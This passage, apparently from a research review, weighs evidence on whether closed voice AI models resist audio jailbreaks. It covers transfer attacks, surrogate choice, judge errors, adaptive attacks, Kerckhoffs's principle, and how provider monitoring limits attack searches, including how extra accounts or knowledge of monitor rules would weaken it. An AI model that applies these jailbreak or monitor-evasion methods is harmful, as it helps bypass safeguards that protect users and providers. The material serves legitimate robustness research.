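$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F \mid R)\,P(R) + P(F \mid V)\,P(V)}$$

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone starts out 30 percent confident that a model is robust. The attack fails on a robust model 98 percent of the time (the other 2 percent allows for flukes and judging errors) and on a vulnerable model 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, it fails on 294 of the 300 robust ones and 630 of the 700 vulnerable ones. So 294 of the 924 failures involve a robust model, and a failed attack raises confidence from 30 percent to about 32.

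A mature attack that failed on only 20 percent of vulnerable models would fail on 140 of the 700. The same observation, that a closed model refuses as usual, would then raise confidence to 294 out of 434, or about 68 percent.

| Chance that the attack fails on a vulnerable model | Confidence that the model is robust after one failure |
|---|---|
| 98% | 30% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 20% | 68% |
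| 5% | 89% |

The closed model does exactly the same thing in every row.

Existing data point to different rows of the table. In the *AudioJailbreak* tests on open models, only 3 of the 72 pairings of a surrogate with a different target produced no successful attacks. If closed models resembled those targets, a zero would be strong evidence of robustness. But all three zeros were on Qwen2-Audio, which was tested with only seven surrogates. At that failure rate, a zero would raise confidence in robustness from 30 percent to about 50. A commercial model with more safety training than Qwen2-Audio, and a design that outsiders don't know, probably belongs higher up the table.

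Suppose a tester thinks their attack is equally likely to be the weak kind, which fails on 90 percent of vulnerable models, or the strong kind, which fails on 20 percent. One failure raises their confidence that the model isn't vulnerable from 30 to 43 percent, and their belief that the attack is weak from 50 to 68 percent. More failures of the same sort won't distinguish very well between a model that isn't vulnerable and a weak attack.

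### Checking the test on a model known to be weak

A positive control can show whether an attack failed because it was weak or because the target resisted it. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it, because a negative result means little if the test would have missed the virus anyway. A transfer study can do the same by sending its recordings to a model that is known to be vulnerable and was not used to build them.

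Feng and colleagues tested ten open models with 100 harmful requests. When a speech filter screened the input, spoken jailbreak prompts that stated the harmful request openly succeeded 0.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 4.4 percent for plain requests. A tester with only those jailbreak prompts would have called the filtered systems safe. A Best-of-N attack that varied the language, accent and emotion succeeded on 44.1 percent of requests against the same models and filter, partly because it had 20 tries at each.

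In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited AdvWave-P, a variant of Kang and colleagues' perturbation method, on 520 AdvBench requests. The perturbations raised the attack success rate from 0.8 to 76.7 percent on Qwen2-Audio and from 41 to 61 percent on LLaMA-Omni, another open model. They also played each model's recordings to the other and found no transfer in either direction.

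The recordings clearly worked on the models they were built for, so the null result can't be explained by recordings that never worked. But LLaMA-Omni is a poor target for testing transfer because it already answers two in five harmful requests when asked plainly. Suppose the transferred recordings raised that rate by 5 percentage points. With 520 requests in each condition, treated as independent samples, the increase would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which a study could easily miss. On Qwen2-Audio, where the baseline is 0.8 percent, the same increase would be more than 4 standard errors. A good control model has to refuse plain requests reliably and still be possible to jailbreak.

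GPT-4o-Audio has accidentally served as a control of this kind, because it withstood the transferred perturbations but not Best-of-N's random alterations. The control is imperfect, since weakness to random alterations doesn't prove weakness to computed perturbations, and one case can't establish that the failure rate is 90 percent. The result is still a good reason to doubt that transfer tests on closed models belong in the bottom rows of the table.

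### Surrogates that resemble each other more than the target

Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, tested transfer under conditions that should have helped it. For each of four open models, they tuned a single perturbation that could be added to any spoken request, using 416 AdvBench requests, and tested it on another 104. Each perturbation succeeded on 82 to 92 percent of the test requests against the model it was tuned for. When they applied each one to the other three models, success fell in most pairings.

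The partial exception was the perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni, which succeeded on 71 percent of requests to LLaMA-Omni2 and 70 percent to MERaLiON, compared with 26 and 7 percent for plain requests. But it also made both models worse at transcribing ordinary speech. Compared with clean recordings, the word error rate, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly, rose from 11 to 43 percent for LLaMA-Omni2 and from 5 to 29 percent for MERaLiON. The perturbation covered a wider range of frequencies than the others, which Wang and colleagues suggest may partly explain both the better transfer and the transcription errors.

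All four models use the same audio encoder, Whisper-large-v3. An attacker targeting a closed model usually knows neither its encoder nor its language model, so these pairings probably overstate how well the method would work on closed models. Wang and colleagues used the encoder to choose which frequencies to alter, and they also tested making that choice with a close relative of Whisper-large-v3 while keeping full access to the target for the rest of the attack. The attack success rate fell from 92 to 78 percent on MERaLiON and from 82 to 55 percent on LLaMA-Omni2, but barely changed on Qwen2-Audio.

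GRM also couldn't be used on a closed model in the form the researchers tested. They added the perturbation to the spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The model computes the spectrogram itself from a recording, and an outsider can only upload the recording. The researchers converted the altered spectrograms back into sound to measure the sound quality, but they list the lack of physical testing as a limitation.

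The models that researchers attack are a narrow sample in other ways too. The four models that Wang and colleagues attacked have about 7 to 10 billion parameters. In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) chose four open models because their first processing stage lets an attacker calculate gradients. That makes sense for building an attack, but it means that ease of attack partly determines which models become surrogates.

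Similar surrogates also make a set of failures look more impressive than it is. If $n$ surrogates have an average correlation $\rho$ between their results, a standard approximation for the number of independent tests they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With eight surrogates and a correlation of 0.7, which is again only illustrative, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.4. In the first example above, eight independent failures would raise confidence in the model from 30 to 46 percent, while the equivalent of 1.4 independent failures would raise it to between 32 and 33 percent.

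### Attacks that other people can't rerun

An attack improves faster when other groups can repeat it, find out why it fails and try it on new targets. The best counts of how often this is possible come from neighbouring fields. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), a review of attacks that extract secrets from the physical behaviour of processors, found that 49.4 percent of the papers came with no code or other material for reproducing the results. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 text jailbreaks, 8 of which had no official code.

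Having the method doesn't guarantee a working attack, either. Chen, Kim and colleagues also built perturbations under two other loudness limits. The perturbations succeeded on 84 and 76 percent of 50 requests during construction, but only on 32 and 40 percent when the researchers reloaded everything and tried again. They haven't found the cause. If they had sent those recordings to a closed model, a failure would have been hard to interpret, because many no longer worked on the model they were built for.

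Researchers also withhold recordings on purpose. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Chen, Kim and colleagues will release optimised attack audio, though the second group plans to release its code, responses and judge scores. This is reasonable because a working recording could help someone misuse a model, but a researcher who wants to try the same audio on a newer voice assistant has to recreate it first.

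All these problems make closed models look safer than they are. An attack that nobody else can run, built on a surrogate unlike the target, will probably fail whether or not the target has weak spots.

### Generous scoring

Several research practices raise published attack success rates, making models look less safe. The fixed-phrase result on GPT-4o-Audio combined two, best-of-ten scoring and an easy goal. Studies can also differ in what they ask the model to do before they perturb the audio. Wang and colleagues measured a 19 percent success rate for plain spoken AdvBench requests on Qwen2-Audio, while Chen, Kim and colleagues measured 0.8 percent for the same model and requests. A written instruction urging the model to comply probably explains much of the gap, though the synthetic voices and judges also differed.

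Automatic judges are often, but not always, lenient. Wang and colleagues had three people check 20 replies for each method. The automatic judge counted 18 successes for both their own attack and the strongest rival method, while the people counted an average of 17.3 for their attack and 14.3 for the rival.

Chen, Kim and colleagues found errors in both directions. A stricter model judging 50 of the attacked requests lowered the attack success rate from 76 to 64 percent. Then one of the researchers labelled 120 replies to attacked audio without knowing which condition each came from, and found more harmful answers than the original judge had, 99 compared with 88. The judge had wrongly flagged 2 of 21 harmless replies and missed 13 of 99 harmful ones. If $a$ and $b$ are those two error rates, a standard correction gives

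$$\text{true rate} \approx \frac{\text{measured rate} - a}{1-a-b} = \frac{0.767-0.095}{1-0.095-0.131} \approx 0.87$$

A stricter automated grader lowered the estimate by 12 points on one sample, and a human reader raised it by 10 points on another. The correction is rough because it relies on a single annotator and only 21 harmless replies. The researchers estimate the corrected rate at roughly 83 to 95 percent.

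These errors affect a transfer rate of zero much less than a positive rate. If three of 50 transferred recordings had really succeeded, and the judge missed each success 13 percent of the time independently, it would miss all three in about one of every 450 tests. Generous scoring makes a zero slightly more informative, because an attack that fails after ten tries per recording has had more chances to succeed. A transfer rate of a few percent, however, could consist entirely of false alarms.

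Testing attacks on old models also exaggerates the danger to people using current products. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the rewording attack on GPT-4o Realtime, they raised a score that was already near the maximum. Testing whether the attack works on GPT-Live would be more useful.

Comparisons between attacks can err in the other direction. Wang and colleagues gave Best-of-N only one random alteration per request because their own method produces only one recording. This is fair for comparing single recordings, but the resulting 48 to 68 percent is weak evidence of what Best-of-N achieves with hundreds of tries.

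### Failures that nobody publishes

It is less clear which way unpublished failures bias the conclusion. If many people send perturbations to a closed model and only those who succeed write a paper, the literature will make the model look weaker than it is. But unpublished failures also slow attackers down, because each new group repeats the same failed attempts. The attacks then stay immature for longer, which makes closed models look stronger.

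Hughes and colleagues are an exception, since the appendix to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes several approaches that didn't work. One search added alterations step by step to find a combination that would work on any request. It raised the success rate on the 60 requests used for tuning, but most versions did worse than unaltered audio on new requests. A second search method produced no steady improvement. They also tried Morse code, which failed because the models couldn't tell long tones from short ones. Safety training didn't cause that failure, so it may not last as models improve.

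They also tried pairing a typed question with a recorded sound on Gemini 1.5. Safety training held up, and they concluded that the strategy might not be very promising, though they stressed that their testing was limited. Within two years, He and colleagues' automated search jailbroke GPT-Audio on most requests with the same combination. The two studies attacked different models, which may explain some of the difference. But a researcher relying on the earlier null result would probably not have run such a long search.

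There is some evidence on whether published attack rates are exaggerated, but it concerns text attacks. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each with the original paper's models, requests and judging rules as far as possible. The reproduced rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below their published rates to 20 points above, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points.

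The reproduction procedure favoured high success rates. When a reproduction fell more than 10 points short of the reported rate, the researchers ran an extra round of repairs and kept the result if it was no worse. They had no matching step for reproductions that overshot. The test also misses attacks that failed and never became papers. It suggests only that published text jailbreaks usually work roughly as described on the models their creators chose.

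### The methods are still changing

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a November 2024 survey, describes audio as relatively underexplored and lists attacks tuned on several kinds of input at once as future work. By March 2026, Krishnan and colleagues had built one for speech. They tuned a string of typed text together with a perturbation in an accompanying recording on eight AdvBench requests, then tested the pair on 480 others. Across their four open models, the joint attack succeeded between 1.5 and 20 times as often as an attack on text or audio alone.

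The ratio is easy to misread, because a twentyfold increase can only start from a success rate of 5 percent or less. On Qwen2-Audio, one text-only attack already succeeded on 90.9 percent of requests, which left little room for improvement. On Google's open Gemma 3N, by contrast, the longest text-only attack succeeded on 3 percent of requests and audio alone had a weak effect, but the two together began to produce jailbreaks. Someone who tested each channel separately would have judged that model favourably.

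Krishnan and colleagues conclude that testing a single channel can substantially overestimate security. Their results support this for models whose weights are fully accessible, but they didn't test whether their joint attack transfers. The attack also needs typed text, so it doesn't directly apply to a smart speaker that accepts only audio. But several closed models accept both audio and text through an API, and the zero reported in *AudioJailbreak* comes from perturbing only the audio.

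Researchers also don't yet agree on which parts of a perturbation make an attack succeed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, altering carefully chosen frequencies succeeded on 92 percent of requests, compared with 83 percent for the same number chosen at random. When Chen, Kim and colleagues applied the same selection rule to AdvWave-P, the rule's selections succeeded on 75 percent of 20 requests, while random selections averaged 86 percent. They call the result inconclusive because the sample was small and the rule was designed for a different attack. Even so, researchers who can't yet explain why their attacks work on open models are not well placed to make them work on closed ones.

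Feng and colleagues' survey tested every attack with the same requests, models and judge, giving a common basis for comparison that earlier studies lacked. Without a filter, success averaged 7 percent for plain requests, 38 percent for requests set inside a story and 46 percent for Best-of-N with altered voices. But the survey did not test closed models or computed perturbations, the attacks whose transfer is in dispute.

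### Which bias is larger

The main bias depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that a closed model is robust because transferred perturbations failed, the biases that make models look safe clearly dominate. Mismatched surrogates, fragile recordings and an untested method can produce a success rate of zero, while lenient judges, easy goals and repeated tries can only inflate the rate.

The measured effects also differ in size. Changing the judge raised or lowered AdvWave-P's success rate by 10 to 12 points, and counting the best of ten tries roughly tripled a rate in one of the *AudioJailbreak* tests. The average success rate against Feng and colleagues' filtered models ranged from 0.4 to 44.1 percent, depending on the attack. Better methods made a similarly large difference to the image attacks on GPT-4o.

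Nobody can yet say whether published research overstates or understates how easy closed assistants are to break. The high published rates mostly come from older models, automatic judges and attacks that succeeded, which may make the assistants look easier to break than they are. But the attackers also had limited budgets and rarely combined their methods, which may make the assistants look harder to break. The number of unpublished failures is unknown, as is the effect of any safety training companies have added since.

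Even a strong bias towards finding closed models safe isn't evidence that they are vulnerable. In the first worked example, the failed attack raised confidence in the model slightly, to about 32 percent. Showing that the test was weak removes a reason to trust the model, but evidence against it has to come from successful attacks.

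## Does keeping the model secret make it safe?

Keeping the weights secret makes a voice model harder to attack, but much of that protection lasts only while attackers have nothing similar to practise on. Security researchers call this security through obscurity because it depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. Distrust of it goes back at least to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs criticised it in an article on military ciphers.

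Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not need secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas gives the standard modern version, that security must lie only in the choice of keys, the secrets that users pick and can change. Under this principle, designers should assume that the enemy already has a copy of the system, but they don't have to publish it.

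### What would the key be?

In a language model, the weights are the obvious candidate for the secret key. A company could publish its architecture, training method and filters, keep the weights to itself, and claim to follow Kerckhoffs's principle. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) proposes two tests for whether a machine-learning defence can reasonably rely on a secret. The defender should be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system should not be able to extract any information about it.

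Weights do badly on the first test. Someone whose cipher key leaks can choose another in seconds, and the leak exposes only what that key protected. A voice assistant uses one set of weights for every user, so a leak exposes all users at once, and a truly new set needs another expensive training run. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* describes Kerckhoffs's requirement about replacing keys as often forgotten.

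Other ways of changing the weights take less computation, but they don't help much. Rotating the model's internals, as in Gupta and colleagues' argument, would produce a different file of weights with almost no computation, but the same recordings would still break the model. Training the leaked model a little further does change its replies, but attacks on speech recognisers still work after such training, as the experiments below show.

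The second test is harder to judge. None of the experiments in the earlier sections recovered a large voice model's weights by querying it, but an attacker doesn't need the exact weights. Unlike a cipher key, which is normally useless unless it is exactly right, an approximate copy of a model can be a good surrogate. Every reply from the target gives the attacker information for building one.

Some defences do have a proper key. Carlini and colleagues give the example of randomness that the system generates afresh each time it runs, which attackers can't learn in advance even if they know the method. The random noise that Peri and colleagues added to incoming speech would be such a key if the system generated it anew for each recording. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, designed a defence for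 classifiers whose attackers know the algorithm but not a secret key. They did not design it to withstand an attacker with full access to the system.

### The case that weak transfer is only obscurity

The argument against reading weak transfer as safety has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A closed model withstands transferred recordings because attackers lack a similar model on which to build them.
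2. That lack is temporary, or attackers can pay to end it.
3. So the protection comes from the attackers' situation and is not a property of the model's behaviour.

The argument that secrecy makes a model safe applies only to computed perturbations. Secrecy gives little protection against read-aloud jailbreaks and misleading combinations of text and sound, which already work on closed models without a similar surrogate model.

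For perturbations, the Qwen2-Audio result supports the first premise, since attacks built on the model itself worked far more often than attacks built on other models. But that result covers only two levels of similarity, a different model and the same model. A better test would vary the similarity in steps and measure how often the attack works at each one.

### Bringing the surrogate closer

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues ran such a test on speech recognisers in *TransferBreaker* (October 2026). Many organisations train a public recogniser further on their own recordings and keep the result private, assuming that the privacy offers some protection. The researchers did the same with four public recognisers in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then attacked each private model without querying it beforehand. They added faint noise to a recording so that the public model transcribed it wrongly,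 then sent the same noise to the private model.

Across all models and languages, the private recognisers' average word error rate rose from 16.4 to 92.6 percent under attack. The rate can exceed 100 percent because it also counts words the recogniser adds. In a separate test on Polish, increasing private training from 30 to 1,000 hours of speech lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 or 5 points, to about 82 percent. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to protect its model after a leak by training it a bit more.

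The researchers then tried to make the attacks stop transferring. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. If $\theta$ stands for the private model's weights, $L_t$ for its error on a recording $x$ with correct transcript $y$, and $\delta$ for a faint noise, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L_t(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

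The inner maximum is the worst noise for the private model. An attacker who has only the public model can't compute that noise. They can compute the worst noise for the public model, whose error is $L_b$, so Nafez and colleagues' first idea was to train against that alone:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_t(x+\delta_b,\, y)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta_b = \arg\max_{\delta} L_b(x+\delta,\, y)$$

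The full method, TransferBreaker, adds noises computed on both models together and a penalty for differences between an attacked recording's internal representation and the public model's representation of the clean recording. It cut the average error rate under attack from 92.6 to 27.8 percent but raised the error rate on clean speech from 16.4 to 18.9 percent.

That low transfer rate depends on the attacker using the public model. Nafez and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence and used it to train their own surrogates, starting from the same public model. One surrogate was trained on a different public speech dataset, and another was trained on the private model's own data and differed from that model only in the random seed. The table averages the results for two of the recognisers in Polish and Portuguese.

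| What the attacker builds the noise on | Word error rate of the defended model | Share of the full-access damage |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 17% | – |
| The public model | 26% | 22% |
| A surrogate trained on other speech | 45% | 68% |
| A surrogate trained on the private data | 49% | 79% |
| The private model itself | 58% | 100% |

The last column shows how far errors rose above the 17 percent rate on clean speech. A tester with only the public model would see errors rise by 9 points and might be fairly satisfied, but an attacker with the weights could raise them by 41 points.

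This strongly supports the first premise, at least for recognisers. The defended model is the same in every row, so only the attacker's knowledge can explain the increase. About two thirds of the increase requires no secret information, only knowledge of the defence and some other speech in the same language. The remaining third depends on the private data or the weights.

### Does low transfer say anything about the model?

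The third step of the argument goes slightly too far. TransferBreaker changed the model's weights, and the defended model does behave differently on recordings built to fool the public model it was built from, but it also became more robust in general. The undefended recognisers had error rates between 84 and 110 percent in these settings even when the attacker used only the public model. The defended ones stayed between 55 and 61 percent when the attacker had their weights.

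However, low transfer and general robustness can move in opposite directions. Nafez and colleagues also tested models trained only against attacks on the public model, without the rest of the method. These are the averages for the same two recognisers and languages:

| How the private model was trained | Attack built on the public model | Attack built on the private model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 92% | Not reported |
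| Standard adversarial training | 41% | 58% |
| Against attacks on the public model only | 25% | 66% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 26% | 58% |

Someone who used a transfer test to choose between the models in the second and third rows would pick the one that is easier to break with full access. The two models' ranking reversed between transfer and full-access attacks in all four combinations of recogniser and language, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the paper has no error bars.

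A company could unintentionally produce the same pattern in a voice assistant. If it trained its model to refuse perturbed recordings made using popular open models, those recordings would stop working, but other perturbations might work as well as before. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened with GPT-4o-Audio.

The figures themselves don't apply to jailbreaks. Any wrong transcript counted as a success for the attacker in these experiments, and that is far easier to get than a useful answer to a harmful request. The attacker also had no refusals to overcome, since the targets were speech recognisers.

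### Can attackers get a similar model?

The second premise is clearly true of products that share parts with a public model. Examples include Nafez and colleagues' private recognisers and the services that AudioHijack successfully attacked, which run Mistral's published weights. A company that reuses a public audio encoder gives attackers an exact copy of one component, and Ziv and colleagues showed that the encoder alone can be enough to plant a command in someone's recording.

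A developer might also release an open relative of its closed model. Google, for example, publishes its Gemma models but keeps its Gemini models closed. If two such models shared an ancestor, the open one could be a much better surrogate than any other company's model. Outsiders don't know how much the voice versions of Gemma and Gemini have in common, and none of the experiments in the earlier sections measures transfer between them.

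A third route is for the attacker to collect a closed model's replies and train another model to reproduce them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' imitations of commercial recognisers were poor surrogates by themselves. Even a model that reproduces a voice assistant's replies well need not share its internal arrangement, and transfer depends on that arrangement if the rotation argument is right.

Extra resources do not fully make up for a lack of access to the model. In one test on Polish, Nafez and colleagues combined six saved versions of a surrogate, which took roughly twelve times the computation, and the defended model's error rate rose by only 2 or 3 points. Even attacks built on the surrogate trained on the private data fell 8 or 9 points short of attacks with full access.

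All of those surrogates also started from the public model the target was derived from. Abdullah and colleagues trained copies of a speech recogniser separately, with no shared starting model, and attacks hardly ever transferred between them. Those attacks aimed for a specific transcript, though, which is harder than causing errors. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o-Audio from scratch on private data, an outsider might spend a great deal on imitating it and still not have a useful surrogate.

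The premise is therefore well supported for private versions of public models but unproven for the best-known assistants, where only a leak would clearly end the attackers' difficulty. Secrecy matters less once a model is retired, but a leak could still help attackers then. Companies often build new models from old ones, and the recogniser results suggest that an attack on a leaked model could still work on its descendants.

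### What secrecy buys

Critics of security by obscurity accept that hiding a design helps. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue for more openness about AI, but they call the idea technically correct, because attackers have more work to do when a system has the best available protections and its builder doesn't explain how it works. They object to making obscurity the main protection, because this creates false confidence and tends to make designers careless. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) takes a similar view that closed designs make attacks harder but that an attacker who adapts can get around them.

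A closed voice model runs on its owner's computers, so hiding the weights also forces an attacker without a good surrogate to search on the target itself, where the owner can log each query, slow it down or close the account. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to withstand what *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) calls "unhindered probing". That requirement makes more sense for a cipher machine that an enemy has captured and can study at leisure.

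A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each try obtains a harmful answer with probability $p$, and the provider flags each try with probability $q$, blocks the reply and closes the account. If the tries are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

$$P = \frac{p(1-q)}{q + p(1-q)}$$

If each try has a $p = 0.1$ percent chance of success and a rather poor monitor has a $q = 1$ percent chance of catching it, the attacker succeeds about 9 percent of the time. Without the monitor, an attacker making 7,200 tries would succeed at least once 99.9 percent of the time. The numbers are illustrative, but the monitor lowers the success rate because the attacker needs so many tries, as most searches on the target do.

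If the weights leak, the attacker can search privately and send only the finished recording. On Qwen2-Audio, recordings built with full access to the model worked in 83.6 percent of tries. With $p$ that high, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of succeeding against the same monitor. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps a provider more if it monitors its service, because attackers then have to search on the service, where monitoring can catch them.

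The formula understates the risk because it covers only one account. An attacker who opens ten raises the 9 percent to about 61 percent, so the rules for opening accounts matter as much as the monitor. The monitor also has few chances to detect a shorter search, such as a 30-round rewording attack, unless it can identify a harmful request from its content.

### Monitoring doesn't need to be secret

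Hidden weights and monitoring are separate defences, though people sometimes treat them as one because closed services use both. Kerckhoffs's test for a defence is how much protection remains once the enemy knows about it. Hiding the weights gives no protection once attackers have them, but a monitor keeps working after its existence is public. For example, the safeguards around GPT-4o kept operating after OpenAI published a description of them.

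Knowing a monitor's exact rules would help an attacker avoid it. If that knowledge cut the share of flagged tries in the example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 9 to 50 percent. That would be a serious setback for the provider, but the monitor would still stop half of the searches, nearly all of which would succeed without it.

Some monitors rely on a secret. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes a classifier with two parts, one that makes the predictions and a hidden one that flags inputs that fool only the first. An attacker who learns about the hidden part can try to fool both. The paper defends the design by arguing that Kerckhoffs only ruled out relying solely on attackers' ignorance. That reading fits Hall and colleagues' position, and it would also allow a company to hide its weights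 as one protection among several.

### Time to patch, and who finds the flaw first

The remaining argument for secrecy is that it gives the company time to fix weaknesses. A company that hosts its own model can update it for everyone in a day, but a developer who has published weights can't recall the copies. If secrecy delays an attack by a year, the company has that year to find the weakness and train it away.

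A company can only fix a weakness it knows about, and Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to argue that secrecy makes it less likely to find out. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine. Well-meaning hackers report the weaknesses they find, and malicious ones exploit them. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one costs something. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a discovery, so the cost deters more of the well-meaning hackers than the malicious ones. (Sunoo Park also co-wrote *The Pitfalls*.)

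Suppose there are 100 equally skilled hackers, 20 of them malicious. Ten of the malicious hackers and 10 of the others find the closed system worth the effort of examining, and everyone else examines the open system. The first person to find a flaw in the closed system is then malicious half the time, compared with 10 times in 80, or 12.5 percent, for the open one. Park and Park prove that the first finder is more likely to be malicious for the closed system in every equilibrium (a state in which no hacker would gain by switching) where anyone attacks a closed system.

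In the model, secrecy also has an advantage, because fewer people examine a closed system and so a break of any kind is less likely. This advantage shrinks as the number of hackers grows, and with enough of them a closed system is more likely than an open one to suffer a malicious break. Park and Park argue that the number needed is realistic. A famous voice assistant surely attracts many people, but few of them may have the skills to compute perturbations.

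The model applies to weights only to a limited extent, because it assumes the owner can fix a flaw once it is discovered and leaves out what happens afterwards. Jailbreaks are difficult to fix completely, and Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI should be compared with biosecurity instead, where repairs are also hard. If flaws are hard to repair, publishing the weights could help attackers permanently and defenders only a little.

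Besides publishing a model's design, openness includes documentation, payments for reported flaws and promises not to sue honest researchers. A company can offer all of these while keeping its weights private, which would make its model easier for well-meaning people to examine without giving attackers a perfect surrogate. The help with OpenAI's voice API that Hughes and colleagues acknowledge was a small step in this direction. Park and Park's result supports this kind of access more strongly than it supports releasing a voice model's weights.

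## What evidence would settle whether a closed voice model is robust?

The best evidence would be that skilled outsiders with access to the model's weights designed attacks specifically for it and failed to jailbreak it. None of the experiments in the earlier sections tested a closed voice model this way. Such a test is a lot to ask of a company, but people who settled for weaker evidence have often been wrong.

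### Why the attacker has to adapt

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because a defence is robust only if no attack gets past it. Since nobody can try every attack, they propose adaptive attacks, in which testers study a defence and build an attack designed to defeat it. They consider tests with ready-made attacks to be "of very limited utility". Those attacks were tuned on older defences, and a new defence may stop them even if a slightly modified version would succeed.

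*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors had claimed that these defences would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on spoiling the gradient that attackers follow, which left the underlying weaknesses in place. The paper's attacks got around the spoilt gradients, breaking six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

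A speech model can look robust by accident. A discrete model turns audio into a fixed vocabulary of sounds, which breaks the gradient that an ordinary white-box attack relies on, so the attack could fail even if the model had many weaknesses.

A defence can hold up against new attacks. Adversarial training did not depend on spoiling the gradients that attackers use. A classifier trained with one well-known version still got 47 percent of attacked pictures right, and the results did not contradict its inventors' claims.

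Inventors then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences and got past all of them, although nearly all of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks. One group had reported 48 percent accuracy under attack. Running the same sort of attack with more and larger steps cut this to 10 percent, and repeating it and adding a different kind of attack cut it to zero.

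One of the 13 defences Tramèr and colleagues tested protected a speech recogniser. It treated a recording as suspicious if the transcript of the opening part didn't match the opening of the full transcript. The defence's inventors had tried three adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues doubted the results because an attack often failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. Such an attack could drown out the original completely, so a failure suggested a mistake in the attack. Their own attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time, with only slightly larger changes than it took to fool an undefended recogniser.

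This check works less well for jailbreaks. Someone who can replace a whole recording can always make a recogniser transcribe something else, but there may be no recording that makes a model explain how to build a weapon. A jailbreak tester therefore needs another way to tell a broken attack from a robust model, such as the positive controls described earlier. Carlini and colleagues suggest building a deliberately weak model and confirming that the attack works on it.

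The same thing has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. For two of the prompt-injection defences, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. In an online competition they ran, over 500 participants beat every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks beat none.

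The three studies broke 32 of 34 defences, at least in part. That isn't a base rate for commercial voice assistants, because the researchers picked most of the targets, only one of the 34 concerned speech, and these were research defences tested one at a time, without the account rules and monitoring that surround a product. But the results are a good reason to give little weight to a claim of robustness that rests on old attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had researchers on the 2025 paper, so the companies know the standard well.

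### Four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Tests differ in what they can exclude. The table ranks them by how much a failed attack would show.

| Evidence | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed public attacks, including transferred recordings | The model is vulnerable even to people with little skill | The model resists those particular inputs |
| Adaptive queries at a stated budget | The model is vulnerable to outsiders with that budget | Outsiders with similar skill and budget would probably fail too |
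| White-box attacks by the developer | The model has weak spots, which outsiders may or may not be able to reach | Weak spots are rare or hard to find, if the developer tried hard and the test worked |
| White-box attacks by outsiders | The same as for the developer's attacks | The best evidence of robustness available, though still not proof |

A success is informative anywhere in the table. The rows matter mostly for failures.

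A model can resist old attacks and still be vulnerable to stronger or unfamiliar ones, as OpenAI's results on a text model show. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, also reports tests of GPT-5.6. After correction of one grading error, GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in a public collection of prompt injections that people wrote in 2025. On several sets of stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent.

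*GPT-Red* also demonstrates adaptive querying, in which the attacker revises each attempt after reading the target's reply. This succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, so a model that withstood Best-of-N might still fall to an attacker that learns from each reply. When Wallace and colleagues ran the attacker on GPT-5.6 in a simulated prompt-injection exercise, it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time, even without system-level safeguards. The low rate is some evidence of robustness because the same attacker had found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, which served as positive controls.

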